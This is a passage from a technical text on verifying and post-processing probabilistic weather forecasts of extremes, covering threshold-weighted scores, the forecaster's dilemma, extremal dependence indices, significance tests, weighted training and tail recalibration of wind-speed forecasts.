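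Pooling stations gives more exceedances, but one storm can affect many stations at once. Suppose the 2,000 forecasts come from 20 stations on 100 days, and exceedances at any two stations on the same day have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the total number of exceedances is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as it would be if the stations were independent, so the standard error rises from 3.2 to 6.9. The 2,000 forecasts provide about as much information as 417 independent ones.

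Allen and colleagues' tests treat all forecasts as independent, but neighbouring stations in central Europe often get rain from the same weather system. If forecast errors in the number of exceedances had an average correlation of only 0.05 between the 112 stations on the same day, the standard error would be 2.6 times as large, and the p-value for the GEV at 15 mm would rise from 0.04 to about 0.4. Hamill had the same problem with dependence when training a network. He kept at most two grid points from any square about 64 km wide, because otherwise the network overfitted during its first pass through the data.

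Forecasts on successive days can also share errors. If a weather centre forecasts Saturday's weather on Monday and Sunday's on Tuesday, neither forecast can use Saturday's observation, so one unexpected development can spoil both. Bröcker proves that for a reliable ensemble at one place, ranks at least one lead time apart are independent, while closer ones generally are not. A reliable ensemble's daily forecasts for the next day therefore have independent ranks, but its daily forecasts for five days ahead generally do not. In Bröcker's simple simulated example, where each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus random noise, the errors of successive five-step forecasts have a correlation of 0.80.

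Standard tests for a flat rank histogram do not account for correlations between ranks close together in time, so they can reject a reliable ensemble too often. Bröcker's version estimates the correlations between ranks less than one lead time apart and adjusts for them.

A more general remedy is the block bootstrap. It builds many artificial archives by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random, keeping all stations together, and recalculates the result for each. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues used five-day blocks to estimate the uncertainty of their scores and reached similar conclusions with blocks of one and ten days. But the method needs many separate events. If all ten exceedances in an archive come from three storms, the artificial archives contain only those three storms, and the uncertainty interval can be far too narrow.

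Even a global archive contains few cases at high thresholds. *Beyond the record* (2026) counted cases of extreme heat over land in 2022 in the ECMWF reanalysis ERA5, and found 5,129 at the lowest threshold and 610, 28 and 4 at successively higher ones. The count also depends on which data set is treated as the truth. For extreme wind at the lowest threshold, ERA5 had 2,971 cases, while the starting fields of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts had 5,838. Checking the same forecasts against those starting fields instead of ERA5 would nearly double their occurrence ratio.

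## Scoring forecasts of rare events

Calibration checks do not show which of two forecasts is more useful, so developers also compare average scores. For rare events, scoring only the cases in which the event happened favours forecasts that overstate its probability.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.7, the best single-number forecast is 0.7 times the raw forecast. Over all days, this shrunken forecast has a mean squared error of 0.51, compared with 0.60 for the raw forecast. The ranking reverses if we score only the days when the observation was +3. On those days, the raw forecast averages 2.1 and has a mean squared error of 1.32, while the shrunken forecast averages 1.47 and has a mean squared error of 2.59.

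Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and showed that it also affects full predictive distributions. In their simulation, the outcome is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ itself varies with variance 1/3. A perfect forecaster knows μ, a climatological forecaster ignores it, and an "extremist" knows it but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The last column of the table gives a weighted score, explained below, that uses all cases.

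| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best on the highest outcomes because evaluating only those cases leaves out all the false alarms. More generally, if the true density is g(y) and an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the observation, the forecast with the best expected score has a density proportional to w(y)·g(y). If the weight is 1 above 25 m/s and 0 below, that forecast puts all its probability above 25 m/s. After the 21 m/s ensemble forecast, a forecaster who believes a gust above 25 m/s has a 6.8% chance would therefore get the best expected score by forecasting 100%.

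Wessel, Ferro and colleagues trained EMOS on British wind speeds with a CRPS whose weight rose with the observed wind, up to the 90th percentile. For winds above the local 90th percentile, the CRPS was 26% better than with ordinary training. Over all cases, however, the Brier score for exceeding that percentile was 18% worse, because the model forecast strong winds far too often.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that scoring only the observed extremes puts honest, calibrated forecasters at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is greatest when the weather is hard to predict, so this way of scoring is most misleading at long lead times. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the highest outcomes if μ, the predictable part of the outcome, explains most of the variation.

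The choice of cases can also reverse a ranking of weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physical model with three AI models on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. When scored only on the records that occurred, the physical model tended to be best, but the AI models were generally better on weighted scores over all cases. The physical model forecast extremes more often, so its errors were mostly false alarms, while the AI models' errors were mostly misses.

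One of these weighted scores, a threshold-weighted squared error, penalises errors unevenly. With a threshold of 25 m/s, the penalty is 1 for a forecast of 24 m/s followed by a gust of 26 m/s, but 3 for a forecast of 26 m/s followed by a gust of 24 m/s. The score favours forecasts of the mean, which AI models learn to produce when trained on squared error. A single run of a physical model represents one possible course of the weather, so using this score to compare the two arguably favours the AI models.

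### Selecting cases in advance

Selecting cases by the forecast avoids the dilemma. On days when the raw forecast was +3, the observation averaged 2.1, the same as the shrunken forecast. The shrunken forecast's mean squared error was 0.51, compared with 1.32 for the raw forecast. This works because autocalibration concerns only the outcomes that follow a given forecast.

Comparing two forecasters is harder when they have different information. Suppose the outcome is a + b plus noise, where a and b are independent with mean zero, and one forecaster knows only a and the other only b. On days with a high a, the forecaster who knows a is right on average and the other is too low, and the reverse is true on days with a high b. A fair selection of days therefore has to use something both forecasters know, such as the raw ensemble mean.

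Selecting cases by their forecast also leaves out events that nobody expected. An evaluator can include them by fixing a threshold in advance and scoring every case, whether or not the observation exceeded it. For example, the Brier score for gusts above 25 m/s evaluates every forecast at that one threshold.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The threshold-weighted CRPS extends this to many thresholds:

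twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The threshold-weighted CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, each multiplied by a weight w(z). It is proper because the weight depends on the threshold z and not on the observation y. The usual choice is w(z) = 1 for z ≥ t and 0 below, which keeps only the part of the CRPS from thresholds at or above t.

Censoring the forecast and the observation at t, which means replacing every value below t with t, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS gives the same score. The earlier ensemble forecast gusts of 18, 20 and 25 m/s and had a CRPS of 2.11 m/s for an observation of 24 m/s. With t = 22 m/s, the members become 22, 22 and 25 m/s and the observation stays at 24 m/s. The distances to the observation are 2, 2 and 1 m/s, which average 1.67 m/s. Subtracting half the average distance between members, 0.67 m/s, gives a score of 1.00 m/s.

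If the observed gust is 15 m/s, censoring raises it to 22 m/s, and the ensemble scores 0.33 m/s because of the member that forecast 25 m/s. An ensemble with no member above 22 m/s would score 0, but it would score 2 m/s if the gust reached 24 m/s. If these are the only two possible outcomes, including the high member improves the expected score when the stronger gust has a probability above 25%. A forecaster who exaggerates is therefore penalized on all the days without an extreme, provided the evaluator keeps those days in the average.

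*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes the threshold-weighted CRPS as the most extensively used threshold-weighted score. It does not replace the ordinary CRPS because, as *Beyond the record* notes, it gives the same score to two distributions that differ only below the threshold. A weight that rises gradually around the threshold t keeps some sensitivity to ordinary values. Another version weights the forecast's quantiles instead of the thresholds, but *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes it as generally less useful because it emphasises parts of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes.

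### The censored likelihood score

The logarithmic score has a censored version too. For a threshold t it is

CSL(F, y) = −log f(y) if y > t, and −log F(t) if y ≤ t

where f is the forecast density. An observation below the threshold counts only as a non-exceedance. Above it, the score splits into two parts:

−log f(y) = −log[1 − F(t)] − log( f(y)/[1 − F(t)] )

The term −log[1 − F(t)] depends on the forecast probability of an exceedance, and the remaining term depends on the forecast distribution of its size. Tail calibration checks both the probability and the size distribution. The related conditional likelihood score keeps only the size term, so it does not change if a forecaster halves every exceedance probability.

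The table compares three scores at a threshold of 25 m/s, using the normal and Gumbel distributions for the 21 m/s ensemble forecast.

| Observed gust | Distribution | Brier score | Threshold-weighted CRPS (m/s) | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | Normal | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 20 m/s | Gumbel | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 26 m/s | Normal | 0.87 | 0.91 | 3.65 |
| 26 m/s | Gumbel | 0.85 | 0.88 | 3.76 |
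| 30 m/s | Normal | 0.87 | 4.84 | 7.47 |
| 30 m/s | Gumbel | 0.85 | 4.70 | 5.61 |

The Brier score is the same for gusts of 26 and 30 m/s because it records only whether the gust exceeded 25 m/s. The threshold-weighted CRPS accounts for the gust's size, but using the Gumbel improves it by only 3% at 30 m/s. The censored likelihood score, which equals the ordinary logarithmic score above the threshold, distinguishes the two distributions much more clearly.

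The censored likelihood score needs a density, which a raw ensemble does not have, and it is still infinite when a gust exceeds the upper limit of the fitted distribution. The threshold-weighted CRPS stays finite and works for any ensemble, so it is more practical for comparing raw and post-processed forecasts. The Brier score is best for a user who acts at a single threshold.

### Wrong tails with nearly perfect scores

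A forecast can have a good average score even if its far tail is wrong. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) show that, for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible one. An earlier result had shown this for the weighted CRPS.

Their proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, and consider the forecast

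F = (1 − λ)G + λH

for a small λ. However small λ is, the tail of H eventually dominates, so F has the wrong tail. But the expected score of F exceeds that of G by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, which is the loss from forecasting G when H is true. This bound shrinks to zero with λ.

For example, suppose the normal distribution for the 21 m/s forecast is correct, and a forecaster issues a mixture of 99% of that distribution and 1% of the Gumbel. The mixture overstates the probability of a gust above 35 m/s by a factor of about 65, and this factor grows without limit at higher thresholds. The expected CRPS, which is 1.53 m/s for the true distribution, rises by only about 0.000002 m/s, which is too small a difference to detect with any realistic archive.

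Asking forecasters for the shape parameter ξ directly and scoring their answers doesn't help, because no scoring function always gives the correct shape the best expected score. If one did, the answer 0.1 would score better than 0.2 for a distribution with shape 0.1, and worse for one with shape 0.2. For mixtures of these distributions, the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with the share of the heavier-tailed distribution, so some mixture must give both answers the same expected score. But every mixture of the two has a shape of 0.2, because the heavier tail dominates, so 0.2 should score better.

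Allen and colleagues show that using many scores at once doesn't solve the problem either, even though a forecast that does well on one score could fail another. Suppose a set of scores is so sensitive that every forecast with a tail heavier than the truth does worse than the truth by at least some fixed amount on at least one score. They prove that if the heavier-tailed distribution is instead the true one, the loss from forecasting the lighter tail has no upper bound across the set. For scores like the CRPS, the loss is the same when forecast and truth are swapped, so every forecast with too heavy a tail also has an unbounded loss, regardless of the size of the error. The set therefore cannot rank imperfect forecasts.

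These results rule out using an average score to verify the limiting behavior of a tail. A GEV regression can still estimate ξ, because a mixture of two GEV distributions is generally not a GEV. Assuming a GEV therefore excludes the problematic mixtures, and the tail can be estimated from the observed gusts. If the assumption is wrong, the forecast may still score well.

The results also do not rule out comparing forecasts at finite thresholds. The Brier score is strictly proper for the probability of a gust above 30 m/s, and suitable scores exist for high quantiles too. Brehmer and Strokorb note that the shape parameter is usually only a tool for estimating such probabilities and quantiles. A weather service that warns at 25 and 30 m/s can therefore compare its forecasts at those levels, but should not treat the ranking as evidence about gusts of 45 m/s.

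### Hit rates and extremal dependence indices

Many weather services evaluate yes-or-no forecasts, such as warnings. The hit rate H is the share of events that the forecasts predicted. The false-alarm rate R is the share of non-events for which they wrongly predicted an event. The odds ratio compares the odds of a forecast event in the two groups:

odds ratio = H(1 − R)/[R(1 − H)]

As events get rarer, these measures usually approach values that are of little use for judging the forecasts. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, illustrate this with 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the rainfall threshold, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate fell towards zero and the odds ratio grew towards infinity.

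Both rates fall because high forecasts and high observations coincide less often further into the tail, while non-events become so numerous that false alarms are a tiny share of them. Ferro and Stephenson therefore measure how fast the hit rate falls in comparison with the false-alarm rate. Their extremal dependence index is

EDI = (log R − log H)/(log R + log H)

It is 0 for random forecasts, for which H = R, and its highest value is 1. The table gives these measures for the raw forecasts in the Gaussian example, with a correlation of 0.7 and the same threshold for forecasts and observations.

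| Frequency of the event | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Odds ratio | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 5.9% | 14 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 27% | 0.74% | 49 | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 16% | 0.084% | 225 | 0.59 |

The relation between forecasts and observations is the same in every row. Someone comparing hit rates would conclude that the forecasts get much worse for rarer events, and someone comparing odds ratios would conclude that they get much better. The EDI hardly changes, slowly approaching the correlation of 0.7. In the Eskdalemuir data, it levelled off near two-thirds.

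Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting the forecast threshold before calculating the index, so that the number of forecast events equals the number observed, because otherwise the index's limit can depend on the bias. After this adjustment, the raw and shrunken forecasts in the Gaussian example have the same EDI, because they rank the days in the same order. The index therefore measures how well forecasts separate events from non-events, but not whether their probabilities are right.

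The extremal dependence index (EDI) improves on an earlier measure, the extreme dependency score, which forecasters could maximise by predicting the event every time. The earlier score also changed with how often the event occurred in the sample. In one of Ferro and Stephenson's examples, raising the event's frequency from 10% to 30% while keeping the hit and false-alarm rates the same lowered the earlier score from 0.59 to 0.34 but left the EDI at 0.67. The EDI still reaches 1 whenever the forecasts miss no events, even if they include false alarms. A symmetric version, SEDI, adds terms in 1 − H and 1 − R, where H is the hit rate and R is the false-alarm rate, and approaches 1 only for nearly perfect forecasts.

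Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, tested the index on operational forecasts of 10-metre wind and found it consistent for both rare and frequent events. Its estimates are still imprecise when there are few events. For the 1% event in the table, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten events and 0.05 with a hundred, assuming independent cases.

### Testing a difference in scores

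Even if two forecasts are equally good, one will have a better average score in any finite archive. The Diebold–Mariano test compares the difference with its expected random variation. For each case i, let dᵢ be the score of one forecast minus the score of the other. The test statistic is

T = √n · d̄/σ̂

where d̄ is the average difference over n cases. If the forecasts are equally good and n is large, T is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

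The estimate σ̂ has to allow for dependence between successive forecasts. For ideal forecasts k steps ahead, it lasts fewer than k steps, as with ensemble ranks, so a common choice is

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₖ₋₁)

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is their covariance j steps apart. Suppose 900 daily forecasts, issued three days ahead, have an average score difference of 0.03 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.40 m/s. Treating the days as independent gives T = 2.25, which is significant. If the differences have a correlation of 0.4 one day apart and 0.2 two days apart, σ̂² is 2.2 times as large and T falls to 1.52, which is not.

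Errors in real forecasts can be correlated over longer periods. An alternative estimator includes lags up to about the fourth root of n and gives less weight to the longer ones. According to Lerch and colleagues, it tends to be more conservative, especially in large samples. For forecasts at many stations, a developer can average the score differences over all stations each day and test the daily averages, so that a storm affecting 50 stations in a day counts as one result rather than 50 independent ones.

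The test is weak for rare events. Suppose the Gumbel distribution for the 21 m/s forecast is right, and a developer compares it with the normal distribution using the Brier score at 30 m/s. The Gumbel gives a 0.8% probability of exceeding 30 m/s, and the normal gives 0.04%. The developer would need about 2,300 independent forecasts like this one for the expected score difference to reach twice its standard error. The wind would exceed 30 m/s in about 18 of those cases, and the result would depend almost entirely on them. The normal approximation for T is unreliable with so few exceedances.

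At even higher thresholds, the test can favour the wrong forecast. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score both favour the forecast with less probability above it. In the Gumbel example, there is a 48% chance that 1,000 observations include no gust above 35 m/s, in which case the normal distribution scores better. Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold rose, tests with these two scores chose the better forecast less often and more often chose a normal distribution whose tail was too light.

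Running many tests produces some significant results by chance, as in predictor selection. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, for example, compared heat forecasts with a baseline at each threshold and lead time, so an isolated significant result among these comparisons would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Weighting a score towards the extremes does not generally make the test more powerful. If one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test uses the ratio of their likelihoods over all the data, which is closely related to the unweighted logarithmic score. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that tests with this score often matched or outperformed those with weighted scores. However, post-processed forecasts are never exactly right, and the one that is better on ordinary days may be worse for damaging gusts. A weighted score is still useful because it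 measures the errors that matter for warnings, although it needs more data.

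## Improving tail calibration during and after model training

The choice of score also affects training. Real models are too simple to represent the true distribution exactly, so the fit depends on which errors the score penalises most.

Suppose forecasts of the mean wind speed are correct, and the standard deviation of the observations around them is 2 m/s on 95% of days and 4 m/s on the windiest 5%. A developer fits a normal distribution with the same standard deviation every day. A standard deviation of 2.08 m/s minimizes the expected CRPS, because nearly all the days are ordinary. Over all days, the model's 90% intervals contain 89.7% of the observations, so the usual coverage check shows almost no error. But on one of the windiest days, with a forecast mean of 20 m/s, the model gives a 0.8% chance of exceeding 25 m/s when the true chance is 10.6%.

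A developer who cared only about speeds above 25 m/s would choose a standard deviation of about 4 m/s. This corrects the forecasts for windy days, but it makes ordinary forecasts twice as wide as they should be and raises their CRPS by 16%. This conflict between ordinary and extreme values, called the body–tail trade-off, arises here because the same standard deviation is used for both kinds of day. It would disappear if the standard deviation could rise with the forecast mean.

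Fitting can also produce a forecast that is calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases and combined two imperfect forecasts. The unfocused forecaster has a flat PIT histogram but the wrong tail. The other forecast was correct above each day's mean but twice as wide below it, so it was tail calibrated but not calibrated overall. The combination with the best logarithmic score (1.52, against 1.53 and 1.58 for the two forecasts alone) gave the unfocused forecaster a weight of 72% and failed both calibration checks. Proper scores measure information as well as calibration, so the best-scoring member of a restricted family need not be calibrated.

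### Training with a threshold-weighted score

One remedy is to train with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which evaluates the forecast distribution only at thresholds above a chosen level t. Because this score is proper, exaggerating a forecast does not improve its expected score.

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues trained EMOS this way on 48-hour wind-speed forecasts for their 124 British stations. With each station's 90th percentile as the threshold, the threshold-weighted CRPS on later data improved by about 1.3% on average and by 2.5% at best, but the ordinary CRPS got worse by 3.6% for a truncated normal distribution and 2.9% for a truncated logistic one. With the 80th percentile as the threshold, the gain in threshold-weighted CRPS (0.8%) and the loss in ordinary CRPS were both smaller. Across station groups, distributions and thresholds, the loss rose almost in proportion to the gain.

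These gains are modest given the trade-offs. Tail calibration improved more clearly, especially at thresholds above the one used in training, and it improved even at the most exposed coastal stations, where the score hardly did. But the models lost skill near the 99th percentile, which is still far below a record gust.

A simulation in the same study helps explain the effect. The data came from a mixture of a normal distribution, which determined most of the body, and a GPD, which determined the tail. When both the normal mean and the GPD shape were unknown, fitting with the ordinary CRPS gave a precise estimate of the mean but could not identify the shape. Fitting with the threshold-weighted CRPS gave a precise estimate of the shape but could not identify the mean. Estimating the shape of a gust distribution would be harder, because the simulated tail had a shape of 0.5, far heavier than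 any in the gust studies, and the fitted family was the correct one.

Weighted training also needs a lot of data. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues repeated the fits with randomly chosen stations, varying how many they used. With 21 months of data, training on single stations brought little improvement in the threshold-weighted score. Consistent gains required many stations, and more for the 90th percentile than for the 80th. Tail calibration, however, generally improved even in the small samples.

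### Keeping the ordinary forecasts accurate

A fit that uses only the threshold-weighted CRPS can go badly wrong below t. A safer training loss adds it to the ordinary score:

loss = CRPS + γ · twCRPS

This gives thresholds below t a weight of 1 and those above it a weight of 1 + γ. With γ = 20 and the truncated normal, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues kept nearly all of the improvement for extremes, while CRPS worsened by 1.6% instead of 3.6%. Including even a small share of the ordinary score therefore prevents much of the deterioration in CRPS.

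Another option is to train two models, one with each score, and average their distributions:

F = λ · F_ordinary + (1 − λ) · F_weighted

If the two models give a 4% and an 8% chance of a damaging wind, λ = 0.6 gives 5.6%. In the British test, this value kept much of the gain for extremes and avoided most of the loss elsewhere. A forecaster can change λ without retraining either model. But averaging widens the distributions, which is unhelpful if they are already wide enough. Simple schemes that relied more on the weighted model when the ensemble mean was close to the threshold brought no substantial gain.

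Researchers at KNMI and Utrecht University tuned the weight itself in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*. They replaced the sudden jump at t with a smooth curve:

w(z) = c + Φ((z − μ)/σ)

The parameter c sets the weight on light winds, μ is the speed around which the weight rises, and σ controls how gradually it rises. The data were winter wind speeds at 47 Dutch stations and 48-hour forecasts from a single run of a 2.5 km model. About 200 settings were tried to find the best compromises between the ordinary CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS at 12 m/s, roughly the 95th percentile.

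For linear models, tuning reduced the trade-off between skill at high and low wind speeds but did not remove it. Compared with ordinary training, training only on thresholds above 12 m/s raised the Brier skill score by up to about 0.2 at speeds above 15 m/s, but the score fell to about −0.5 at lower speeds. A smooth weight reduced both the gain and the loss.

The results were better for convolutional neural networks, which took in the forecast winds on a grid around each station. With a tuned weight and a mixture of a truncated normal and a log-normal distribution, the networks improved above 12 m/s with no noticeable loss below. This fits the explanation that overly rigid models cause the trade-off. But the tuned weight was also nearly constant, so it could hardly do much harm. It rose only from 1.4 at 5 m/s to 1.7 at 12 m/s, whereas one of the weights tuned for linear models rose 50-fold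 over the same range. When the researchers used the networks' weight to train a linear model, the Brier skill score rose by at most about 0.02, so a developer can't simply copy a weight from one kind of model to another.

Above 17 m/s, the linear model with the sudden jump at 12 m/s still had the best Brier scores, ahead of all the networks. The test covered only seven months, and the uncertainty was very large above 15 m/s, so this is weak evidence for choosing a model. It does show that a network with better average scores is not necessarily better for storms.

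### Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration

A weighted score still rewards information and calibration together. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues therefore also tried to correct tail calibration directly, by adapting an idea that Wilks had proposed for overall calibration in 2018. They added a penalty to the average CRPS:

loss = average CRPS + γ · TMCB

TMCB stands for tail miscalibration. To calculate it, the computer takes the m training cases in which the observation exceeded the threshold and sorts their excess PIT values from z₁ to zₘ. Then

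TMCB = (1/m) · Σ |O · zᵢ − i/m|

where O is the occurrence ratio. With many exceedances, the penalty is close to zero when both conditions for tail calibration hold.

Suppose the forecasts implied 3.2 exceedances but four occurred, with excess PIT values of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The occurrence ratio is 4/3.2 = 1.25, and multiplying the PIT values by it gives 0.375, 0.75, 1 and 1.125. The penalty is the average absolute difference between these values and their targets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which is 0.19. If the forecasts had implied four exceedances, the penalty would have been 0.075.

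The penalty has to include the occurrence ratio. When Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues penalised only unevenness in the excess PIT values, their networks moved large amounts of probability above the threshold. The excess PIT values became more uniform, but the networks predicted far too many exceedances and the other scores got much worse, which is a version of the forecaster's dilemma.

If the model can represent the true distribution, the penalty does not change the fitted distribution in a very large sample, because the true distribution is tail calibrated. With a misspecified model, γ determines how much accuracy the developer gives up for better calibration in the tail.

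The main test used 72-hour forecasts of 10-metre wind speed at the same 124 British stations. Training data ran from April 2019 to December 2020 and test data from January 2021 to March 2022. The threshold was 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile across all stations. Complete training records would contain about 2,000 exceedances, although many would come from the same storms.

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues tested EMOS, a distributional regression network and a generative network. The first two used a truncated normal distribution. The generative network turns random numbers into a sample of 250 possible wind speeds, so it needs no distribution family. The table shows the changes at γ = 5 relative to ordinary CRPS training. Positive numbers are improvements, and those for the two networks are based on averages over 100 training runs.

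| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Weighted score | −0.1% | +0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| EMOS | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −1.2% | −187% | +65% |
| Distributional network | Weighted score | −0.1% | +0.3% | +10% | +49% |
| Distributional network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −0.7% | −16% | +2% |
| Generative network | Weighted score | −0.2% | +0.4% | +1% | +49% |
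| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −2.0% | −42% | +57% |

The overall miscalibration of EMOS rose by 187%, but from a small base, and in absolute terms calibration improved more in the tail than it worsened overall. The penalty had made the forecasts slightly too wide. The 4.8% loss in CRPS is still substantial, given that adding dozens of weather variables to simple EMOS improved it by 7% in the German gust comparison.

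The weighted score looks like the better first choice. It improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% in all three models and barely worsened the CRPS. The tail penalty made even the threshold-weighted CRPS worse each time, so the forecasts became less accurate above 12.5 m/s as their calibration there improved. This can happen because tail calibration allows errors on different days to cancel. The comparison is not entirely fair, since γ = 5 has a different meaning for a score in metres per second than for a unitless penalty. In EMOS, larger values of γ brought further improvements in the tail up to a point, but the fits with the tail penalty also became less stable.

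Penalising *overall* miscalibration can worsen tail calibration. In the distributional network, the penalty improved overall calibration by 41% but made tail calibration 59% worse. In the generative network, it improved both, probably because it widened the forecasts and fewer observations fell outside the 250 sampled values.

### The same network trained a hundred times

To see how much the randomness in training matters, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues trained each network 100 times with the same data and settings.

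The 100 distributional networks had nearly the same CRPS and PIT histogram, but their tails were very different. Some were reasonably well calibrated above the threshold and others were severely miscalibrated, although all of them used a truncated normal distribution. The generative networks also varied widely, and none of the 100 was calibrated in the tail. A developer who trains one network and checks only its CRPS therefore learns little about its tail calibration.

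Adding the weighted score or the tail penalty made the networks much more alike. The worst ones improved most, while those that were already well calibrated sometimes became slightly worse. This is probably why the tail penalty improved the distributional networks by only 2% on average. A developer should check the tail before correcting it, since a correction estimated from few exceedances adds noise.

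The Dutch networks varied from run to run too. The researchers trained ten networks with the same settings and averaged their forecast distributions, which made the Brier scores much more consistent.

The tail penalty is also awkward to compute for a network, because networks normally learn from small batches of data, but the occurrence ratio and the sorted excess PIT values depend on all the forecasts together. A batch of 2,048 British forecasts contains only about 50 exceedances of 12.5 m/s. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues therefore trained the networks on the CRPS first, then adjusted them with the penalty, using the whole training set at every step. Developers with a much larger archive or network may find that this takes too much computation.

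### Recalibrating finished forecasts

A weather service cannot always retrain a model, because it may have bought the forecasts or training may be too expensive. It can instead recalibrate the forecast distributions with a correction learned from past forecasts and observations, preferably ones not used to train the model.

The standard method, which Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed in 2018, uses a single map for the whole distribution. The map is the distribution function of past PIT values:

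T(u) = P(F(Y) ≤ u)

The new forecast is T(F(y)). For example, if only 93% of past observations were at or below the forecasts' 95th percentile, T(0.95) = 0.93, and a wind speed that the raw forecast gives a 5% chance of exceeding now gets 7%. If T is known exactly and strictly increasing, the new PIT values are uniform:

P(T(F(Y)) ≤ u) = P(F(Y) ≤ T⁻¹(u)) = u

This global map corrects each forecast percentile in the same way, whatever wind speed it corresponds to. Most days in the archive are calm, and on a calm day the 98th percentile may be 10 m/s. The map therefore mostly reflects errors in the upper percentiles on calm days, which may be quite different from errors above 25 m/s.

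The global map can also miss tail errors completely. Shahroudi and Kull constructed an example with two equally common types of forecast, one giving a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold and the other 10%. Both probabilities were right, but each type had errors elsewhere in its distribution, and these cancelled in the pooled PIT histogram. The map therefore had nothing to correct, even though only 37% of the exceedances fell in the lower half of the forecast tail, where half should have fallen.

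### A separate correction for each range

*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) divides the possible outcomes into ranges and corrects the forecast separately in each one. For wind speed, the ranges might be below 15 m/s, from 15 to 25 m/s, and above 25 m/s.

For a range from a to b, the method first takes the part of the forecast distribution that lies inside it:

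F_g(y) = [F(y) − F(a)]/[F(b) − F(a)]

It then learns a map T_g from the past observations that fell in that range, just as the global method learns T from all observations. A second step corrects the probability of the range itself. If the raw forecast gives range g a probability Δ_g, the new probability is

m_g = c_g · Δ_g / Σ c_j · Δ_j

An algorithm adjusts the constants c until the average forecast probability of each range equals its observed frequency. For a value y in range g, the corrected distribution is

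F̃(y) = m₁ + … + m_(g−1) + m_g · T_g(F_g(y))

The corrected forecast is always a valid distribution. If the maps and constants are exact, its average probability for each range matches how often outcomes fall in that range, and the PIT values within each range are uniform. For the top range, these are the two conditions for tail calibration. If the maps are estimated, the conditions hold on the data used to fit the correction, up to rounding from the finite sample, but Wessel and Allen do not prove that they will hold on new data.

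With only two ranges, the probability correction multiplies the odds of an exceedance by the same factor every day. A factor that raises a 2% probability to 4% also raises a 30% probability to 47%, even if the 30% was correct. The average frequency will be right, but some individual probabilities may be wrong.

Wessel and Allen tested the method on ten public regression data sets, with 768 to 45,730 cases each, and two prediction models. They divided each data set into five ranges with equal numbers of outcomes. On held-out cases, their method had the lowest calibration error within the ranges for every data set and both models. The global map improved overall calibration but left large errors within the ranges. For a protein structure data set, the average error within the ranges was 0.445 for a linear model's raw forecasts, 0.328 after global recalibration and 0.0006 with the new method.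 Overall calibration was often slightly worse than with the global map, but applying that map afterwards mostly fixed this.

The top range in these tests contained a fifth of all outcomes, so the tests provide little evidence about extremes. A second test, on German electricity prices, was more relevant because it included a rarer event, negative hourly prices. These sometimes occur when generation exceeds demand, and they occurred in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. Wessel and Allen corrected a neural network's day-ahead price forecasts for 2019 and 2020, refitting the correction every week to data from the previous 182 days.

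The raw forecasts were well calibrated overall and gave roughly the right frequency of negative prices, but they exaggerated how negative the prices would be. The calibration error within the negative range was 0.061 for the raw forecasts, 0.064 after global recalibration and 0.005 with the new method. The CRPS worsened by about 2%, from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour. At the average rate, each 182-day window contains about 80 hours with negative prices, and these tend to come in runs, so the correction was based on fairly few separate events.

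### PostTail

Shahroudi and Kull developed PostTail, a method that corrects the forecast at one threshold t, such as a warning level. It uses two maps. The occurrence map r(p) is how often outcomes exceed t when the forecast probability of exceeding t is p. The severity map s(u) is the share of past exceedances with an excess PIT value of u or less.

Let p′ = r(1 − F(t)) be the corrected probability of an exceedance. For y > t, the corrected probability of exceeding y is

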